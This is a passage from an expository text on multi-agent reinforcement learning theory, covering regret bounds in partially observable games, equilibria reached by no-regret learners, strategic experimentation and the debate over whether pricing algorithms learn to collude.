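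A game is weakly revealing if any two different mixtures of latent states lead to different probabilities of observations. The size of this difference can be measured with a matrix that has one column for each latent state, listing the probability of each observation in that state. The matrix's smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which it can scale the difference between two mixtures, and the game is α-weakly revealing if this value is at least α, where α > 0. With two states and a signal that is right with probability p, the value is 2p − 1, which is 0.6 for a signal that is right 80 percent of the time and 0.02 for one that is right 51 percent of the time. The regret bound of Liu, Szepesvári and Jin contains a factor of 1/α², which is 900 times larger for the less accurate signal.

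If single observations are not enough, as with the three types of peer, the definition can use windows of several steps. But the number of samples in the guarantee then grows exponentially with the length of the window, which is unavoidable in general. For the combination lock, only a window of all 20 presses would be long enough, so using windows doesn't help the learner.

The condition applies to all the agents' observations taken together. In poker, no player sees the others' cards, but the players' hands combined contain everything relevant that has happened so far. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin show that games of this kind, in which players never forget what they have seen and done, can be written as weakly revealing games with α = 1.

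### Optimistic maximum likelihood

Their learning method extends the optimism of UCB1 from single options to whole models of the game. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the data observed so far. If a peer has answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, the model with the highest likelihood has an accuracy of 70 percent. The log-likelihood is about 2.2 lower for an accuracy of 60 percent and about 8.2 lower for 50 percent. A learner that keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within 3 of the highest would keep accuracies from about 58 to 80 percent. An optimistic learner would then act as if the peer were right 80 percent of the time.

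When one algorithm controls all the players, each episode works like this:

1. Keep every model of the game whose log-likelihood is within a margin β of the best.
2. For each player and each combination of deterministic policies, find the highest value that any remaining model gives.
3. Treat these values as the payoffs of a one-shot game and compute an equilibrium.
4. Play it, record what every player saw and did, and return to step 1.

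Every episode provides evidence about the model, and the model determines the value of every policy. The learner therefore doesn't have to try each policy separately, as it would if it ran UCB1 with policies as options.

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove that Nash regret then grows like √K. Nash regret is the most that any player could have gained in each episode by changing only its own policy, summed over K episodes. It measures stability, not how much the players earn. Two hunters who settle on hare in the Stag Hunt have no Nash regret, though each would earn twice as much if both hunted stag.

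The other factors in the bound are polynomial in the numbers of latent states, joint actions and joint observations. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and so does the number of samples. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions. The version for longer windows also takes random actions to gather information, and the bound doesn't include the reward lost on them.

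The computing time is far worse because step 2 goes through every combination of policies. In the earlier example, the caregiver alone had 618 trillion plans for five rounds. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin present the method as efficient only in its use of samples.

### Seeing only one side

A learner that controls one player usually can't see what the others observe. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin show how much this matters with essentially the following game, in which a guard tries to stop a courier. A fair coin flip determines whether the courier takes the northern or the southern route. At each of 20 stages, the courier picks one of two streets, only one of which has a camera. The courier always knows where it is but can't see the cameras. At the end, the guard blocks the southern gate if a camera has shown the courier going south, and the northern gate otherwise.

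The courier therefore never gets through in the north. In the south, it gets through only if it has avoided all 20 cameras. The courier knows the guard's rule, and the players' joint observations fully reveal the state, so α = 1. Yet finding the safe route is like opening a combination lock with about a million possible sequences.

If the courier could watch the guard's screen after each run, one trip along the southern route would be enough to find a safe street at each stage. The recording would show which streets on that route had cameras, and wherever one did, the other street at that stage would be safe.

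Many video games offer such replays. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove that a learner with access to them can keep its regret at order √K in weakly revealing games, whatever the other players do. Regret here is measured against the maximin value, the most the learner could guarantee itself if all the others played against it, so a learner with low regret may still fail to take advantage of weak opponents.

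Replays help only if each step's observations are revealing. In another of their examples, the opponent has two actions, one of which would expose the state of a lock at the next step. The game counts as weakly revealing with two-step windows, but the opponent always chooses the other action, so the learner still has to search through the combinations even though it sees everything the opponent sees. An algorithm that controls all the players can choose the informative action, whereas a learner on its own depends on the opponent to choose it.

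### An opponent that responds to the learner

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* combines hidden states with an adaptive opponent. It bounds policy regret, which compares the learner's performance with how another policy would have done against the opponent's responses to that policy. The opponent uses a fixed rule to choose its policy for each episode from the learner's last m policies, including the current one. If the learner keeps the same policy, the opponent's response stops changing by the mth episode.

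The analysis separates how the world works from how the opponent behaves. Suppose a manufacturer's parts arrive on time 90 percent of the time if the supplier hurries and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. Under a friendly contract the supplier hurries in 80 percent of cases, so 80 percent of deliveries are on time. Under a strict contract it hurries in 20 percent of cases, so half the deliveries are on time. The contract changes how often the supplier hurries, but the 90 and 40 percent stay the same because they describe the world. A learner that estimates the two parts separately can keep using what it has learned about the world when it changes its policy.

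The paper defines an operator J that updates the learner's predictions after each action and observation by applying W and then G. W depends only on the world and describes what would follow each action the opponent might take. G weights these possibilities by the probability of each action, given the opponent's history and the learner's policy.

This separation always exists, but the learner may be unable to find it. An on-time rate of 80 percent also fits a supplier that always hurries on roads where one delivery in five is late anyway. A manufacturer that saw the supplier's overtime bills could tell the difference. The paper assumes the learner has evidence of this kind, so any error in its model of the world must show up in its own observations within κ steps, however the opponent responds. The courier has no such evidence, because nothing it sees before the end depends on where the cameras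 are. The exponential lower bound for the courier's game therefore does not contradict the paper's much better guarantee.

The algorithm works in stretches called epochs and uses one policy in each:

1. Keep all models of the world and the opponent that fit the stored data almost as well as the best one.
2. Among these models, find the policy and model with the highest predicted value, including the predicted response to that policy.
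3. Play the policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes and discard the data, because the opponent is still reacting partly to earlier policies.
4. Play it for up to 2^e more episodes in epoch number e, and store the data.
5. After each of these episodes, compare the chosen model with the one that now fits best. If it fits much worse, end the epoch early.

Suppose the opponent remembers five policies. If no epoch ends early, a million episodes span 19 epochs, and the learner discards only 76 warm-up episodes. A learner that changed its policy in every episode would never see the opponent's response settle.

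Some policies chosen optimistically will be bad, and the test in step 5 guards against this risk. The last of the 19 epochs could take up about half of all episodes, so one bad choice there would add a lot of regret. The paper proves that without the test, a single mistake can last for a number of episodes proportional to the total.

Large errors end an epoch quickly. Suppose the chosen model predicts success in 80 percent of episodes but the true rate is 60 percent. Its log-likelihood falls behind the true model's by about 0.105 per episode on average. If the test allows a shortfall of 20, the epoch ends after about 190 episodes, with about 38 fewer successes than predicted. A model that predicts 70 percent lasts for about 890 episodes and falls about 89 successes short. Smaller errors last longer but lose fewer successes per episode, and this trade-off leads to regret of order √T.

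### What the bounds say

With high probability, policy regret after T episodes is at most of order

H·√(β̄·d·T) + m·H·log T,

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode and m is the opponent's memory. β̄ is H times the margin β within which the learner keeps models, and it grows with the number of unknown quantities in the game. The last term, which grows only logarithmically with T, is the cost of the scheduled warm-up episodes.

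The remaining symbol, d, is the Eluder dimension, which is roughly the largest number of policies the learner could try in a row such that each might still reveal an error that all the earlier ones missed. It is about the number of options in a bandit problem, and it would be about a million for the combination lock, since success on one sequence gives no information about failures on the others.

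Even for a small game, d and β̄ are large. With ten steps, five latent states, two actions and five observations for each player, and κ = 1, the paper's formulas give about 25,000 for d and 15,000 for β̄, ignoring constants, logarithms and the terms for the opponent. The main term then exceeds the largest possible regret until T passes dβ̄, about 375 million episodes. If the learner needed two steps of observations instead of one, this threshold would be 25 times higher.

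The paper also proves a lower bound of order √(d·T), so no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly with d and T. The proof uses a game that is equivalent to an ordinary bandit problem. The learner picks one of d routes, sees exactly which state it is in, and gets a reward with probability 1/2, or slightly more on the best route, while the opponent has only one action. The lower bound therefore doesn't establish how much regret hidden states or adaptive opponents must add, and the paper leaves the best dependence on H and m open.

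### Which opponents qualify

The opponent must follow a fixed rule, and its response must vary smoothly with the learner's policy. A customer who buys whenever the chance of faulty goods is at most 10 percent, and never buys above that, violates the smoothness condition.

The paper extends the guarantee to opponents with no fixed memory limit, as long as their memory fades so that the influence of an old policy is multiplied by some γ below 1 in each episode. The warm-up then takes about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. With T = 1 million episodes, that is about 145 for γ = 0.9 and 1,450 for γ = 0.99.

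The guarantee requires that, after a warm-up, the opponent's response depend only on recent policies, which rules out many learners. Fictitious play gives the first round as much weight as the latest one. A novice that permanently improves after ten consultations is also ruled out, because no warm-up can return it to its earlier behaviour. The algorithm itself stores data from all its epochs, so the guarantee covers exploration against an opponent that reacts to recent policies but not against a second copy of the algorithm that is also exploring.

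### Sharing information to save computing time

In step 2, the algorithm has to find the best policy across all plausible models, and no fast method for this is known. Planning in a POMDP is hard even for a single agent with a known model. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, might be a shortcut because it requires planning for only one model at a time, but the learner would still have to solve a planning problem with hidden states. According to the paper, Qiu and colleagues analysed posterior sampling in 2023 for POSGs in which one algorithm controls all the players or the opponent doesn't react. Whether it also keeps policy regret low against adaptive opponents is an open question.

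Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, combine two conditions to make both the number of samples and the computing time manageable. Observations must be informative, in a sense close to weakly revealing, and agents must share much of what they see. For example, each agent might tell the others everything it observed and did, one step late, so that only its latest observation is private. Cars from the same fleet could share information about the road this way.

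Sharing information removes the endless nesting of beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Using only their shared information, all agents can compute the same probabilities for the latent state and for one another's private information. They can then plan as if the shared information were the visible state of an ordinary stochastic game, in which each agent picks a rule for turning its private observation into an action.

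But common information grows with every step. With four joint actions and four joint observations, each step has 16 possible action-observation pairs, so there are about 10²⁴ possible histories of 20 steps. When observations are informative, the agents can forget most of the history, because recent evidence soon outweighs old beliefs. If they needed only the last three steps, there would be just 4,096 histories to consider.

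Either condition alone is not enough. Liu and Zhang prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is then PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With both conditions, their algorithm learns an approximate equilibrium with a number of samples and a computing time of order

(A·O)^(C·γ⁻⁴·log(S·H·O/(γ·ε))).

A, O and S are the numbers of joint actions, joint observations and latent states, H is the number of steps, and ε is the allowed error. C is a constant, and γ now measures how informative the observations are. This growth is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent rises only with the logarithm of the problem's size. It is much slower than exponential growth for very long games, but not necessarily for short ones. In a ten-step game with S = 5, A = O = 4, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the exponent would be about 130 if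 C were 1, while listing every ten-step history would need an exponent of only about 10.

The guarantee covers the agents' policies at the end of learning, so it doesn't limit the reward lost during learning. The equilibrium may also be a poor one. For agents with a shared reward, finding the best joint policy by this method involves an NP-hard step unless the game has extra structure. Decoupling is one such structure that helps. Each agent acts on its own part of the state, observes only that part and contributes separately to the reward. Decoupling excludes peers that get better by being consulted, as do the independent transitions that make some known cooperative games easier to solve.

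### A stationary opponent

Exploration is easier if the opponent uses the same policy in every episode. Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, study a learner that repeatedly plays a game like poker against such an opponent. The learner treats its own history within the episode as the state. Each history can arise in only one way, so the possible histories form a tree. The opponent's hidden cards and strategy become part of the unknown probabilities of moving from one history to the next.

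The learner can then treat every policy as an option in a bandit problem and apply UCB1's principle. The number of policies again grows exponentially with the number of situations in which the learner has to act. Shah and colleagues make this practical by sharing data between them. The value of a policy is the sum, over all terminal states it could lead to, of

probability of reaching the state × total reward on the way there.

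The rewards are known from the rules of the game. The probability of reaching a terminal state depends only on chance and the opponent, as long as the learner takes the actions that lead towards that state. Playing any policy that takes these actions therefore provides evidence about the same probability, even in episodes that end in other states. A policy's margin of error depends on how much evidence the learner has about the least-tested of its terminal states, so the margin can be narrow before the learner has ever played that policy.

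As a result, the regret bound has one term per terminal state instead of one per policy, and the computing time for each decision is polynomial in the size of the tree. Shah and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, which has tens of states, Leduc poker, which has hundreds, and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, which has millions. The method consistently did better than the available alternatives, especially in the larger games.

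The doorkeeper is a stationary opponent too, since it follows the same rule in every episode. The tree for 20 presses has more than a million terminal states, so a method that takes longer as their number grows is still slow. Sharing data means the learner doesn't have to test each policy separately, but the learner still has to find one sequence among a million.

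## If every agent keeps its own regret low, does the group do well?

Low regret for every agent doesn't guarantee a good result for the group. Single-learner theory counts only the learner's own reward, but in a game one agent's actions can reduce another's reward, so all the agents can have low regret and still do badly together. One agent's experiments can also inform the others. If agents share information but don't affect each other's rewards, low regret for each would be good for the group, but a self-interested agent may prefer to leave the exploring to others.

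### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator draws a joint action at random from a distribution that all the players know, and privately tells each player its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player would gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and play one fixed action. In symbols, for every player i and every fixed action a′,

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)],

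where uᵢ is player i's reward and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium of the one-round game is a CCE in which the players' actions are independent.

Learners with low external regret end up close to a CCE. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof:

1. After T rounds of play, let a mediator pick one of those rounds at random and recommend the actions that the players took in it.
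2. A player who follows the mediator expects its own average reward over the T rounds.
3. A player who always plays a′ expects the average reward that a′ would have earned against the others' recorded actions.
4. The most a player can gain by ignoring the mediator is therefore its external regret divided by T. If every player's external regret is sublinear, this gain goes to zero, and the record of play approaches the set of CCEs.

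This set can contain outcomes with very different rewards. In Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get −6 for a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random and average −2. But if one plays scissors and the other paper, with the roles assigned at random, both average 0. A player who always played rock instead would also average 0, and always playing paper or scissors would do worse. This outcome is therefore also a CCE, so low regret is compatible with an average of either −2 or 0.

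By contrast, mutual defection is the only CCE in the prisoner's dilemma, as Liu and colleagues point out. With the payoffs used earlier, players who keep their external regret sublinear therefore earn about 1 each per round instead of 3.

Low regret guarantees each player at least the average reward it could secure if all the others played against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this minimum is the equilibrium value. Some other games also limit how bad a CCE can be for the group. For example, Tim Roughgarden's work on "smooth" games shows that when drivers choose routes whose delays grow linearly with traffic, their total travel time in any CCE is at most 2.5 times the minimum. The prisoner's dilemma has no such limit, because its designer can make mutual cooperation arbitrarily valuable without changing the CCE.

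### Steering a learner that has no regret

A learner with low external regret can also be manipulated. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study an optimizer who knows that its opponent uses a no-regret algorithm. The optimizer can earn about its Stackelberg value against any such learner, and much more in some games. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer could earn per round if it committed to fixed probabilities for its actions and the learner chose the best reply.

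The following table adapts their example. Each cell gives the optimizer's reward, then the learner's.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play bottom while the learner plays right. But if the optimizer commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

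Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimizer plays top for 500 rounds, and the learner plays left. At that point, left has a score of 50, right has 0 and middle has −500. The optimizer then plays bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. After 50 of them, left's score has dropped to 0 and the learner moves to right. Middle is now the best reply, but its score needs 450 more rounds to recover, and by then the game is over. The optimizer earns 2 in each of those last 450 rounds, or 900 in total.

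The learner earns 0 overall. Always playing middle or always playing right would also have earned 0, so its external regret is zero. Deng and colleagues prove that much the same plan works against every mean-based algorithm, including EXP3 and multiplicative weights. A mean-based algorithm rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is far below the best action's.

Swap regret is the most a learner could have gained by following a rule that assigns one replacement to each action, such as "whenever I played right, play middle instead". In the example, that rule would have earned 450 more, so swap regret detects the problem. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner has sublinear swap regret, the optimizer's average payoff per round is at most the Stackelberg value plus an amount that shrinks to zero. If all players have sublinear swap regret, their play approaches the set of correlated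 equilibria, in which no player would gain by disobeying the mediator even after hearing its recommendation.

A learner can keep swap regret low by running a separate no-regret algorithm for each of its actions and combining their outputs. In Hartline's simplest analysis, this multiplies the regret bound by the number of actions. But swap regret is still measured with the other players' actions held fixed, so keeping it low also leads to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. POSGs usually have both private information and several moves, and Hartline notes that games with either need even stronger conditions to prevent manipulation.

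Finding the best way to steer a learner can be hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a sequence of actions whose average payoff per round against a mean-based learner is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible, even if the optimizer knows the learner's exact rule. The result is about the worst cases among large games, so it gives a learner little protection in a game with six cells, where a person can work out a profitable plan by hand.

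### Waiting for someone else to explore

Agents can also fail as a group even when they don't affect each other's rewards. Suppose two farmers each earn 5 a season from their usual crop. A new crop would earn 10 every season if it suits the local soil and nothing if it doesn't, and both farmers think it has a 0.3 probability of suiting the soil. Planting it for one season would show whether it does, and each farmer can see the other's field.

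With two seasons left, a farmer who tries the new crop expects to earn 3 in the first season. In the second, the farmer can pick the better crop and expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, for a total of 9.5. Sticking with the usual crop earns 10, so neither farmer tries the new one. Yet if one did, the other would expect 5 + 6.5 = 11.5, and their combined expected earnings would be 21 instead of 20.

With three seasons left, a farmer whose neighbour won't run a trial benefits from running one. The table shows a farmer's expected total, depending on what the two farmers do in the first season.

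| | Neighbour tries the crop | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer tries the crop | 16 | 16 |
| Farmer waits | 18 | 15 |

Each farmer would rather let the other try the crop first. If they can't agree on who goes first, they have a symmetric equilibrium in which each tries it with probability 1/3. With probability 4/9 both wait, and then only two seasons remain and nobody ever runs the trial. Each farmer expects 16, the same as a farmer with no neighbour to learn from.

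Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. In 1999, Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed a model in which players share an uncertain option and see all of one another's results. Information is a public good in this model, so players free-ride on one another's experiments. But Bolton and Harris also found an encouragement effect, in which a player experiments more now because good results would persuade others to experiment later.

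In a variation on the crop example, a new crop must pass two tests, each with probability 1/2. Each test costs the farmer who runs it 2, and a crop that passes both is worth 10 to each farmer. A lone farmer would expect to lose 0.5 by starting, since the first test costs 2, the second costs 2 half the time, and the crop succeeds a quarter of the time (−2 − 1 + 2.5). If a neighbour will run the second test, the first farmer expects to gain 0.5 by starting. The neighbour is willing to run it if the first test succeeds, because the second test then costs 2 and brings an expected 5.

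The encouragement effect depends on players having something left to learn after the first good result. In 2005, Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps studied a version in which a single success proves that the uncertain option is good, so no further experiments are needed and the encouragement effect disappears. In every equilibrium where players base their choices only on their current beliefs, they experiment too little. They do better by taking turns than by all experimenting at the same reduced rate, but they still collect information too slowly.

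Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the group here would do well in the long run if each farmer's regret against the better crop were sublinear, because the sum would be sublinear too. But a farmer who cares more about this season than about distant ones may have no reason to keep regret that low. The self-interested agents of Banihashem and colleagues, who could give up on the better option forever, failed to do so for the same reason.

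### Recommendations that make exploration worthwhile

Someone who controls what agents know can sometimes get them to explore without paying them. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry analysed this in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014). Suppose drivers arrive one at a time and choose between two new roads. Road A saves 2, 6 or 10 minutes with equal probability, and road B saves 1 or 9. Each road saves every driver the same amount, but nobody knows how much until someone has driven it. The first driver takes road A because it saves 6 minutes on average and road B saves 5.

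If a navigation app publishes every result, the second driver tries road B only when road A saved 2 minutes. When road A saved 6 minutes, nobody ever tries road B, though it would save 9 minutes half the time.

The app can do better by keeping the first result private and recommending road B to the second driver if road A saved 2 or 6 minutes. A driver told to take road B can infer that road A saves 4 minutes on average, and so prefers road B. A driver told to take road A can infer that it saves 10, so drivers follow the recommendation in either case. From the third driver on, the app can recommend the better road. These later drivers save 7.67 minutes on average, compared with 7.17 if the app publishes everything.

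This sometimes leaves the second driver worse off on average. When road A saves 6 minutes, that driver gives up those 6 minutes for an expected 5, and would refuse if the app revealed what it knew. The method also works only if road A, the favourite, might turn out to save less time than road B is expected to. If road A always saved either 6 or 10 minutes, no recommendation would persuade a self-interested driver to be the first to try road B.

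Mansour, Alex Slivkins, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Steven Wu extended this approach to agents who play a game with one another in each round. Their recommender finds every action that agents would be willing to try under some honest recommendation policy. Its regret relative to the best such policy stays bounded if rewards are deterministic and grows only logarithmically if they are random. But the recommender has to see everyone's results, and the agents have to know and trust its policy. Neither condition holds when peers consult one another without a central coordinator.

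### The dispute over pricing algorithms

When firms set prices, a result that is good for the sellers as a group can be bad for customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. Each firm chose among 15 prices, and the state was the pair of prices from the previous round. The firms explored by choosing prices at random, and did so less often over time. Neither knew anything about the market in advance, and they couldn't communicate.

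Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 percent at the competitive equilibrium to 100 percent at monopoly. The firms reached 70 to 90 percent across a wide range of settings. They averaged 85 percent in the main experiment of 1,000 sessions. Profits fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Firms that gave little weight to future profits earned much less, with profits of only 16 percent when each round counted 0.35 times as much as the one before. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude by punishing deviations.

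Others think that the algorithms had failed to discover better strategies. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that buy and sell a storable good, with an application to batteries. These algorithms also quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could be the cause. They found that a regulator may be able to prevent such outcomes by intervening while the algorithms learn. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov simulated more sophisticated algorithms that exploited the seemingly collusive ones. That would be hard if effective punishment protected the high prices.

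A shortage of random trials can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, profits tended to be highest when the firms explored extensively. With three firms, more exploration and slower learning raised profits from 64 to about 75 percent. But when a firm tries a price early on, its rival is also choosing at random, so the firm learns little about how the rival will respond once the rival has settled on a strategy. By then, both firms have almost stopped exploring.

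In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of firms in almost the same market, then switched off learning and examined the final strategies. Prices were again high, about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But with a more flexible plan, a firm could have raised its long-run profit by 17.5 percent on average against the partner it had trained with.

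Both findings can be true because the first test sends the firm back to its old strategy after the cut. Suppose a firm normally earns 10 a round. It undercuts and earns 14, but its old strategy then responds badly to the rival's lower price and earns 4 in each of the next two rounds. Over the three rounds, the firm earns 8 less than it would have without the cut. A better plan might be to undercut, respond to the rival's lower price with one that earns 7, and undercut again after the rival raises its price. That plan earns 21 every two rounds instead of 20.

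Other tests count against deliberate punishment. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price even after a forced price increase, which makes little sense as a response to cheating. In 914 pairs, every starting point led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched firms from different pairs, prices fell to about 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When matched with a grim-trigger opponent, 77 percent of the trained firms undercut it within four rounds, ending cooperation that the opponent would have continued.

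The two studies still disagree about how close the firms come to a best response. Calvano and colleagues reported that both firms were playing best responses in about half of their sessions, with an average loss of 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that both firms did so in one of 1,024 pairs. They suggest that the earlier study's check considered only one change at a time. They also trained five pairs until their strategies stabilized, as in the earlier study, and the available gain fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to show how much further training matters.

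*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that high prices can also arise from a simpler error, in which firms repeatedly fit an incorrect model of demand and choose the best price under it. Suppose each of two firms sells 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and has no costs. The competitive equilibrium price is 3.33. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, a firm that ignores its rival will see sales of 10 minus its own price and conclude that the best price is 5, which is also the monopoly price. The paper finds that prices can become correlated even when the firms explore independently.

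Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the interaction between pricing algorithms matters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports in its review that margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The evidence doesn't show whether the software punished price cuts or failed to explore them.

A test for external regret would detect these prices whatever their cause. With the demand formula from the simulations, two firms that both charge 1.77 earn about 0.32 each per round, compared with 0.22 at the competitive equilibrium. If one firm had charged 1.60 while its rival stayed at 1.77, it would have earned about 0.35, so each firm has an external regret of about 0.03 per round. Hartline describes proposals to regulate pricing algorithms by checking that their regret is low. Such a rule would help customers because it would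 stop the sellers from doing well as a group.

The simulations also leave out most of the profit lost while the firms learn, which regret would include. In a typical setting, the firms in Calvano and colleagues' simulations needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes exploration during training as a kind of "costless pre-game". When one firm explores by setting random prices, it also makes learning harder for the other, whereas the farmers' trials gave other farmers free information.

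### When continued randomness helps cooperation

In some games, agents that never stop choosing at random cooperate more. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied agents that gradually shift towards actions with higher estimated long-run value but receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. The strength of this bonus is η. For two actions, let z be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and D the difference between their values. An agent's preference then changes at the rate

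dz/dt = D − ηz.

Without the bonus, every past difference in value permanently affects an agent's preference. The bonus makes these effects fade over a time of about 1/η, so an agent keeps a strong preference for an action only if that action remains better. Geng and colleagues prove that without the bonus, learning can't settle stably on any equilibrium in which all actions keep positive probability. In a version of matching pennies with two states, play became chaotic when the agents weighted future rewards heavily. A bonus of η = 0.1 made play converge to choosing each side half the time.

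They also studied a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 5. After either defects, both earn nothing until the environment recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a partner that always cooperates, cooperating is worth 40 in total, while defecting once and then cooperating again is worth about 16. With a partner that always defects, defecting is better by 1. Agents can therefore get stuck in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

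Solving the equilibrium condition of Geng and colleagues for these numbers gives the following stable outcomes.

| Strength of randomness (η) | Chance that each agent cooperates | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start | 0.03 or nearly 4 |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 4 |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start | 0.13 or nearly 4 |
| 5.5 | 51% | 0.13 |

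At η = 1.5, agents that start out defecting still cooperate often enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and its advantage then grows until they almost always cooperate. At η = 5.5, the randomness outweighs that advantage, and the agents cooperate only about half the time, too rarely to keep the environment healthy.

Randomness helps here only because the environment already rewards sustained cooperation. In an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma, D is always −1, so agents cooperate less than half the time however large η is. The theory also assumes that every agent uses the same learning rule and that value estimates adjust much faster than behaviour. Agents therefore always know what their actions are worth given how the others currently behave, so they learn nothing new from random choices. The randomness weakens old habits, whereas exploration would help them find out what a peer can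 do. The agents also see the full state, so the result doesn't cover games in which they must infer a peer's hidden abilities.
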